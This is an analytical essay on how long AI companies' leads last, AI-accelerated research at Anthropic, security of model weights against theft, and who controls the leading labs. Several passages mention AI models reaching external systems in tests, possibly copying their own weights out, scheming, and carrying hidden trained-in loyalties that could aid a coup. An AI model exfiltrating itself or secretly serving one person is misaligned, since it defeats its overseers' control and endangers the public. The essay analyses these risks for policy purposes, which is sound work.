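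Rivals might speed up because their new data centres come into use, their own AI starts helping with research, or customers move to them and bring money. They might slow down if they have been learning from the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. These companies train on the outputs of American models (*distillation*), copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, and buy training material months later at a fraction of the price.

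The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over Chinese companies by about 6.5 months. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the institute thinks that should give them a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. So if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

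This helps a slowdown by all American companies, but helps a single company much less, because its nearest rivals are American, have plenty of chips, and don't depend on its models nearly as much. A company acting alone has to plan on the three months in the first row of the table. That is near the low end of the two to nine months that Greenblatt assumes for Plan C, and the company will have less if its rivals speed up.

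### Does AI research make leads longer?

Most of the hope for a longer lead comes from recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. The company that starts first could keep getting further ahead, but that depends on what happens when the rival reaches the same stage.

Suppose Companies A and B both improve by one unit a month, and A is six months ahead. On 1 January A's system becomes good enough to double A's pace. B reaches that level on 1 July and doubles its pace too. In those six months A gains 12 units and B gains six, so the gap grows from six units to 12. But B now improves by two units a month, so it needs six months to reach A's current level, and A is still six months ahead.

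When the feedback works equally well for everyone, a company's lead grows in capability but not in time. The larger gap helps a company that wants its AI to do something its rivals' AI can't. It gives no extra time to a company that wants to do safety work, and could mislead it badly. At the end of June, A's managers would see a gap of nearly 12 units and B advancing one unit a month, and conclude that they could stop for a year. If they stopped, B would catch up in about six months, because the feedback would speed up B's progress too.

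In the opening section's example, where A's lead grew to sixteen months, B's research never sped up. A lead gets longer only if the feedback works better for the leader than it later does for the follower. That could happen if the leader had many more chips or kept its methods secret. The feedback could instead work better for the follower, because it knows which methods worked and can skip the ones that failed.

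The feedback could also be too weak to sustain itself. Each improvement speeds up research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Suppose that an improvement makes research 20 per cent faster and the next one takes 30 per cent more work. Each step then takes 1.3/1.2 as long as the one before, or about 8 per cent longer, and progress slows down unless the company adds people and chips. If an improvement makes research 50 per cent faster instead, each step takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first step took two months, an endless series of steps would fit into 15 months. In practice some limit would end the acceleration before then, but even a few months of it might give a company a very large lead.

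### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published the best evidence on how strong the feedback is. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

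METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

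Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Greenblatt, who wrote the most detailed version of Plan C, underestimated how soon AI would affect the pace, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

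METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. It also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

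The study doesn't show that Anthropic is increasing its lead over its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. In either case, the difference could come from the measurements. Finding out whether Anthropic's lead is growing would require studying its rivals in the same way.

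Outsiders also can't check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, part of Anthropic's speed comes from knowledge that a rival could use too, and its advantage would shrink if departing staff shared that knowledge or someone stole it.

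### Why the loop needs people, chips and secrecy

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not yet continue without human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. Amodei similarly writes, in a passage Lifland quotes, that AI can't yet build its own successor without human help but may be able to in the near future.

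This helps to explain why individual staff report much larger gains than the company as a whole. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, the whole company could still be going only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of

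1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on 55 per cent of the work, with none on the rest, makes the company about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI on that 55 per cent would make it only about 2.2 times as fast. To go much faster, the company has to automate the remaining 45 per cent. Anthropic has already run into this limit, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, because people can't review code as quickly as AI writes it.

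The amount of code is a poor guide for the same reason. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times the code implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

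Experiments are another possible limit. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting. METR found no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it saw more data, and it isn't confident in its current view. If chips turn out to be the limit, the company with the most chips will tend to gain the most from the loop, even if another company started it.

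Copying makes a long lead harder to keep, particularly when the lead depends on using AI for AI research. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have gained most from American models in coding, where they are closest to the frontier. Coding is also the skill AI most needs for AI research. American companies can hide a model's reasoning from its users, but they can't hide the code it writes, and anyone can test that code by running it. A company that wants the feedback loop to itself therefore has to keep its best coding model in-house. It loses sales by doing so, and this doesn't affect American rivals that train their own coding models.

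Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence than METR does. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-complete automation of its research by the end of 2027. Even if either forecast is right, it would remain unclear who benefits. If three American companies reach that point within three months of one another, the first has at most three months to use its advantage before the others start to speed up too.

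### What a decisive advantage would take

A decisive strategic advantage requires more than the best model, because the model has to run on chips, and the leading company owns only some of them. Suppose it owns a share *s* of the chips in use for advanced AI, and its software gets *k* times as much useful work out of each chip as other people's software does. Its AI does as much work as everyone else's combined when

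*k* = (1 − *s*) / *s*.

With a fifth of the chips, the company needs *k* = 4, and with a tenth it needs *k* = 9. Scher and colleagues' figure for software progress, a factor of about three each year, gives a rough idea of the lead required. If the work a chip can do improves at the same rate, a fourfold advantage is about 15 months of progress and a ninefold advantage is two years. No company has a lead that long over its American rivals. But if software progress ran five times as fast, the 15 months would shrink to three. This is the strongest argument that a small lead could become decisive, and it holds only if the rivals haven't sped up as well.

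Even if the company did as much AI work as the rest of the world, it would still depend on other people for physical things. Its data centres need as much electricity as a city, and they are large buildings at known addresses, so a government can cut off the power or send in the police. Weapons, robots and new chips have to come from factories, and a modern chip factory normally takes several years to build, many times longer than any lead in the table. The company could try to get access to existing factories through payment or persuasion, or use its AI to build much faster than people can, but either attempt would use up part of the lead.

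The company would also need the cooperation of other countries. In an essay about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power "the most important ingredient" for frontier AI and credits the democracies' advantage in it to companies in several of them. Advanced chips depend on American designers, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machinery, so no single company controls the supply. If the leading company turned on its rivals and their governments objected, those suppliers could stop selling to it. This weakness matters more to a company that expects its advantage to last for years than to one that already has every chip it will need.

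A state comes closer to having all of this, since it has an army, a power grid and allies. The US government could combine and protect the chips of several companies, which would greatly raise *s*. But then the government would hold the advantage, and the company would be one of its contractors.

### Measurements that would settle it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing test scores may not reflect how far companies have automated research. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. This matters for Plan C because Greenblatt and Larsen assume in their roadmap that safety research gains less from automation.

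The most useful step in measuring leads would be for one outside evaluator to test the best unreleased models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same date. METR has now had roughly that kind of access at one of the three. The evaluator would also have to record when each company finished training its models, so that it could state the gap in months. Repeating the study after six months would show whether the gap was growing in months or only in capability.

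The same evaluator could estimate *r* when a company slows down. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's training delay until January are small chances to see whether rivals speed up, hold steady or slow down too. To test whether the feedback is self-sustaining, a company would need to set aside a team with a fixed number of people and chips and see whether the team's pace kept rising as the company's AI improved.

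Outsiders can more easily test how much copying matters. Anthropic says that its new protections may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation, and the protections hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards 13 months over the next year or so. If it stays near seven, Chinese companies were gaining less from distillation than the institute thought, or they have found another way to get the same benefit.

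## Keeping the model and its secrets from being stolen

All these estimates assume that rivals catch up through their own work. A rival that copies the leading company's weights catches up as soon as it runs the copy, whether the lead was three months or nine.

The thief also avoids most of the cost. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual reference on the subject, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights mainly needs chips to run the model and a description of its design, which the weights may reveal. RAND thought running the model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The filters that send some of Fable's users to a weaker model run on Anthropic's side, so a copy of the weights would not include them.

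Theft does the most damage during a pause. In the earlier example, a company with a five-month lead stops at the handoff level and spends three months making its AI trustworthy. A thief who copies the model in the first week has an AI that makes research 40 times faster, has had none of the safety work, and may be scheming. The company can't recall the copy, and each further week of the pause helps the thief. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

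A Chinese company that stole the model but had only a sixteenth of the leading company's chips could run about a sixteenth as many copies of it. The leading company would still get more work out of its AI, but it would no longer be the only one deciding how carefully to use an AI that capable.

### Three things to steal

| What gets out | What the other side gains | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model, ready to run | Few copies, kept on isolated servers, with limits on how fast data can leave |
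| Training methods | Better models for years, given chips and engineers | Letting each person know only part; staff screening |
| Abilities, copied from the model's answers | A cheaper model that can do some of the same things | Limits on use, spotting bulk collection, not selling the model |

The weights are the easiest to guard because they are one very large file. Most people who use the model don't need to read the file itself, so a company can give researchers an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. If the file is five terabytes and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 58 days. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

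Methods are much harder to protect. Researchers keep them in code, documents, chat messages and their own heads, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). People at their workshop said the transformer is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a trick that halves it gives whoever learns it about eight months of progress, more than twice the usual gap between leading American companies.

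A stolen method is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. American rivals have all three, and they can learn a method by hiring someone who knows it. So leaked methods threaten a lead over other American companies more than stolen weights do, while the reverse is true for a lead over a foreign state.

Secrecy about methods also conflicts with giving safety research away, which Clymer's plan and Amodei's race to the top both recommend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of a valuable secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Anyone who had learned it early could have made every later model they trained more useful and better aligned. Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper that made the idea public.

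Customers can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In December 2023, a developer quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* said it offered its best models only through an online interface to keep control of the weights and source code. Customers can still collect answers through that interface. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit distillation with part of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after using about a tenth as much computing power. (DeepSeek's widely cited figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.) Developers can limit the number of questions per account and look for suspicious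 patterns, but a determined customer can open more accounts, so only keeping the model in-house prevents distillation completely.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords, access controls, encrypted disks |
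| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on a few monitored servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | An interface that resists copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; vetting of investors; four layers |
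| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world; nobody alone with the weights; eight layers |

Layered security helps because an attacker has to get through every layer. If each layer stops half of all attempts and they fail independently, two layers let through 25 per cent of attempts, four let through 6 per cent, and eight let through 0.4 per cent. Real layers often fail together, for example when a trusted employee can bypass several. The company also has to protect every copy of the model, because a thief needs only the worst-protected one.

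RAND is more cautious about its highest security level. It says a system at level 3 or 4 can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. On the highest levels, their views ranged from believing that the level 3 measures would stop anybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

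Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a matching scale for methods, based on the same five attackers. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. At level 5 for methods, nobody works remotely, staff can't travel freely, and the company may need living quarters on site.

### Where the companies are

Outsiders can't confidently place any of the companies on this scale. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the safety research group FAR.AI, a security researcher said that the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". She said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which wouldn't meet level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the measures that the lower levels require to protect methods, but that is a guess about the industry as a whole.

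By early 2025, Anthropic had built an in-house security team and had promised to sweep its offices for listening devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. It also tied further protections to model capabilities, such as the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. In May 2025 it strengthened its cybersecurity for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. But TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted that the company itself judges whether it has kept to its policy.

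The April lapse that let outsiders use Mythos happened on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of the company. This was much less serious than a theft of the model's weights, since Anthropic could cut the outsiders off. But the lapse suggests that the company's access controls were too weak for a model it had called too dangerous to release.

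In the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic warned investors about theft by foreign states and by its own staff. Spies might get jobs there under false identities, and outsiders might pressure employees into sharing secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone has tried. But Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed its next training run to improve its defences against theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

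In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had set up tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it planned to move more research into them to protect its methods. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security projects. Amodei says he'll extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

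These steps resemble parts of RAND's top two levels, which call for isolated weights and, at level 5, software from only the most trusted sources. The 18,000 repairs are real improvements, but the number doesn't show how many of the flaws could have let a thief reach the weights, or how many remain. Amodei says AI is now finding similar numbers of flaws across the industry, so other companies presumably have as many and may have fixed fewer.

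Anthropic is far from meeting at least one requirement of RAND's level 5, which allows only hardware that the company makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. It relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing, and has warned that the big cloud companies also compete with it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 on chips run by SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok. *Confidential computing* could make rented machines safer by keeping data protected even while the chip is working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the right next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024.

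A company also has to guard against its own AI, which already runs inside its defenses. Anthropic's models have reached external systems during badly configured tests, and a more capable model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

Secrecy makes all of this hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see the real one, but accepts that something moved because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the companies should help, but Mowshowitz writes that they aren't getting the full access employees have, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. METR ran into the same limit when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. A company that guards its methods more closely against theft can show less to the people who are supposed to confirm that it is using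 its lead for safety.

### What security costs in speed

Security at the lower levels slows research very little. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good basic practice, and level 3 protection for methods is roughly what careful defence contractors already do. Level 4 changes daily work. Research on sensitive methods moves to networks with no outside connection, reading the most sensitive material requires two people, and staff can't use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

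The same rules would slow AI systems that do research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with wide access may reveal a project's secrets to a user who isn't supposed to know about it. Restricting what the assistant can read makes it less useful, and METR thinks most of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from AI assistance.

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals and expects to need its lead in ten months. Strong security would slow its research by a fifth while its rivals keep their pace, so its lead would shrink to one month. Without the extra security, it would keep all three months unless somebody stole the model, which would erase the lead. A company that cares only about the average length of its lead should accept the slowdown only if it thinks the chance of theft over those ten months, without the extra security, is above two in three.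 If the measures slow research by only a twentieth, the threshold falls to one in six.

This calculation assumes that the only harm from theft is a lost lead, which is roughly how a company that mainly wants to sell a better product would see it. For a company trying to end the acute risk period, theft also gives a dangerous model to somebody who may be careless with it, so that company should accept the slowdown at a much lower chance of theft. A rule that made every American developer meet the same standard would remove most of the disadvantage. Amodei's proposed law would make companies assess their security before training a new model.

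Some measures reduce the conflict between security and speed. A good interface lets hundreds of people work with a model that only a few can copy, and AI that writes secure software quickly makes it easier to replace outside code. But the strongest protections take years to set up, because they need special buildings, vetted staff and checked supply chains. A company that waits to start until it has a lead worth protecting will probably lose the lead before the protections are ready.

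### Holding out against a state

The case that a company could protect its model alone depends partly on it having to do so only briefly. One definition of state-proof security is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of theft at that level of security is only 1 to 3 per cent during a three-month pause. Over the six-year slowdown in Plan A it would be 27 to 49 per cent, so security good enough for a company's pause might not be enough for a treaty. The company might also use a better AI than its attackers have to find and fix security flaws, and it could keep its best model off the internet if it was willing to give up the sales.

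RAND was more pessimistic in its 2024 report. It judged that standard methods and products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that level 5 was "currently not possible". It thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach that level. Sceptics of the two-year definition doubt that anyone could protect a file in constant use for that long. Attackers are also getting better tools. In 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding assistant to attack about 30 targets, a few of which they breached.

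The constant monthly risk is also the weakest assumption in the optimistic calculation. A state would put far more effort into attacking a company that seemed about to get a decisive strategic advantage. The closer the company came to being able to end the danger, the more likely it would be to face level 5 attackers instead of level 4 ones. A company working alone might well protect an ordinary commercial lead for a few months, but protecting a lead that other governments saw as a threat to their survival would be much harder.

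Government help would make theft significantly harder. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that a company can't find out. Governments can also vet staff far more thoroughly than an employer can, and they have long experience building and inspecting secure facilities.

Government help would make the company less independent. If its best researchers needed security clearances, officials would in effect decide who could work on its most important models, and some foreign researchers would probably have to leave. If it needed approved buildings, the government could withdraw the approval. The government might also want control in return for its protection, and a company that couldn't guard its model without the government would find it hard to refuse.

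How much this matters depends on what the company wants to do with its lead. Under Plan B, the government is already securing the lead, so the company loses little by accepting its protection. Under Plan C, a company might accept officials' advice on spies and still decide for itself when to pause, at least until it needed measures that only a government can provide. A company that planned to carry out a pivotal act without anyone's agreement would have to hide its intentions from the people guarding its computers, or do without guards.

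## Who inside the company decides

Giving only a few people access to a company's best model makes it harder to steal, but also makes it easier for those people to use it for themselves, because hardly anyone else is in a position to notice.

Any plan in which a company uses its lead to work on safety needs someone who can order a halt while continuing still looks profitable. At each of the leading companies, the chief executive can do that. It is less clear who could overrule a chief executive who refuses to halt, or who wants to use a decisive system to gain power. The companies have rules for this on paper, and OpenAI's directors have used theirs once.

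### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its November listing and an accompanying private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The new shareholders got almost no control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes two special shares that carry power but no right to profits.

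The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of its directors. They include Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and they don't set strategy.

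The seven co-founders hold the other share through a company they own together. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes. If no majority agrees, they generally follow the votes of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

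The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a director it can't appoint alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright, while the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, a founder, its president and Dario Amodei's sister.

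Suppose the trust's three directors want to stop a training run, Amodei wants to continue, and the founders' three directors back him. The seventh director then has the deciding vote, so neither side can win alone. If that director sides with Amodei, the trust can't appoint a replacement without the committee's agreement.

Before the listing, the trust didn't use all the power it had. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, found that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust still hadn't filled the seat in October. It may have had good reasons, such as a slow search for the right person, but for about five months it lacked the majority that was supposed to be its main safeguard.

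The trust also gets advance notice of certain major decisions. loops gives the example of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model, which the trust's directors could then try to block. But Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't see how someone might dissolve the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of shares for limited matters, vote with them. Once enough founders leave, their share disappears and the trust becomes the dominant power.

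Mowshowitz calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. The same is true of the board's safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be excellent at checking whether the company followed its procedures, but MIRI wanted people in command who would recognise a dangerous AI when the company's own researchers disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Neither man's career has prepared him for that.

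### OpenAI's Foundation and Google's founders

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. But according to the New Yorker reporting that Mowshowitz discussed in April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so most of them would be voting on their own seats if the Foundation tried to remove the corporation's directors.

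The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee has the clearest formal veto at any of the three companies. When Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, cleared the restructuring, she said the committee could require safeguards and even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. She also said the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety questions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who was not on the corporation's board. OpenAI has to tell Jennings's office before significantly changing its governance, which gives the office a chance to object.

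This veto applies to product releases. In the scenarios that worry Greenblatt and Yudkowsky, the danger comes earlier, while the company is training a model or using it to build the next one. A committee that can block a product but not a training run could not intervene during that period.

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. It is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each. Together they have a little over half the votes, so they can elect the whole board. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. DeepMind's leaders can stop their own projects, but if Alphabet's chief executive wants to continue, they can only argue or resign.

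| Company | Who chooses the board | Who could impose a halt on the chief executive | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust: three directors, and a fourth with consent. Founders: three | A board majority | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | A board majority; for releases, the safety committee | The Foundation, after notice to Delaware |
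| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, in practice Page and Brin | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Alphabet's board, with Page and Brin |

### The week the board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, the nonprofit's board had full legal control of the company. Investors had no board seats, and Altman owned no special shares. On paper, the board was a stronger check than Anthropic's trust is now.

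In the New Yorker's account, as Mowshowitz relays it, OpenAI's directors could learn little through ordinary channels. Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman, and sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Another director, Tasha McCauley, learned from an employee in a corridor that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it.

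Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house. He returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The new directors promised an inquiry into his conduct, but it produced no written report.

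The board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman. It lost because the company's value depended on employees who could leave, and most of them preferred Altman, or at least the company he had built and the shares they were about to sell. The directors also gave them almost no evidence to support the decision. A board that had explained itself and had a successor ready might have won, but the episode shows that the right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use unless the staff will work for the replacement.

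Years earlier, Altman had also informally promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. In 2023 only one of them wanted him gone. The board was alarmed when it learned of the promise, because Altman had in effect picked two people to take its place in deciding whether he should leave.

### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between one and two per cent. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, complained, the chief technology officer told him the commitment had never been realistic.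 OpenAI dissolved the team the next year.

In the earlier example of a five-month lead, safety research got 60 per cent of the company's computing power during the pause. The superalignment team was promised a third of that share, at a time when no company was a month from being overtaken. Nobody outside management could enforce the promise.

In 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. This could help, since a manager who isn't also raising money has less reason to hurry a safety review. But if that manager can't stop a release, the change only moves the teams further from the person who can. Outsiders can learn little from this beyond how Altman thinks his time is best spent.

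In the autumn, some OpenAI employees privately questioned the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers, according to Long Yue, who was relaying a report by The Information. OpenAI said the researchers had improperly shared information with outside organisations. Nobody has made public what they shared. If they shared training methods, most companies would have dismissed them too, and the defences against theft described earlier depend on rules against such sharing. But if it was evidence of danger, OpenAI removed the people a safety plan relies on. Their colleagues may not know which it was, and will be more careful about talking to outsiders either way.

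### When leaders no longer need staff

Employees got Altman reinstated as OpenAI's CEO in 2023, and in other circumstances employees could stop a leader who was doing something terrible. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument also covers heads of state and generals.

Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken many people. Soldiers and officials have to carry out the orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A leader whose soldiers, programmers and administrators are AI systems doesn't face this risk if the systems obey whoever is in charge.

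The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is to be exposed. If it needs the help of 1,000 people and each has a one per cent chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82 per cent. Real conspirators would choose their 20 for loyalty, making exposure even less likely.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about hidden loyalties. Someone with access to training could make a model that behaves normally for everyone but secretly serves one person. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, perhaps to systems that an army later buys. This is the same danger as scheming, except that the model secretly pursues a person's goal instead of its own. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training can fail to remove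 a deliberately hidden behaviour.

Their remaining concern is that a project's leaders could keep its strongest abilities in strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves, while everyone who might oppose them has weaker tools. A longer lead widens this gap, and a company that follows Plan C creates it on purpose. During the pause, only insiders can use its best model, and good security makes that group as small as possible.

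A company executive who wanted to seize a country would still lack an army, and the police could still raid the data centre and arrest them. The danger looks much more serious once the armed forces and ministries run on the company's AI, because AI secretly loyal to the executive would then be working inside the institutions meant to stop them. Nobody has documented such an attempt, so the argument rests on what AI could make possible. It weakens if several companies have comparable systems.

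### Rules for the AI and for the people above it

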